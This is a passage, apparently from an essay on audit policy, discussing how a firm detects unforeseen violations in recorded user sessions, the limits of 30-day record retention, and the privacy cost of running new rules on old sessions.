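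To detect a single unforeseen violation, the auditor mostly depends on somebody noticing its effects. For example, a user sees money missing or a supplier receives an unexpected payment, and the complaint identifies the session. The reviewer can then open that one record with the user's consent, without a statistical search.

After such a discovery, the firm can write a new rule and run it on old sessions to look for similar cases, but only if it still has the records. If it keeps records for 30 days, a complaint in December can't lead to a search of September's log. Running new rules on old sessions also conflicts with the promise that a rule will apply only to later sessions, and users lose protection they had when their sessions took place. The firm could reduce this harm by first counting the matches without opening any records. If a new rule matched three old sessions, the auditor and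 the users' representatives might reasonably approve a review, but if it matched 50,000, they should narrow the rule first.
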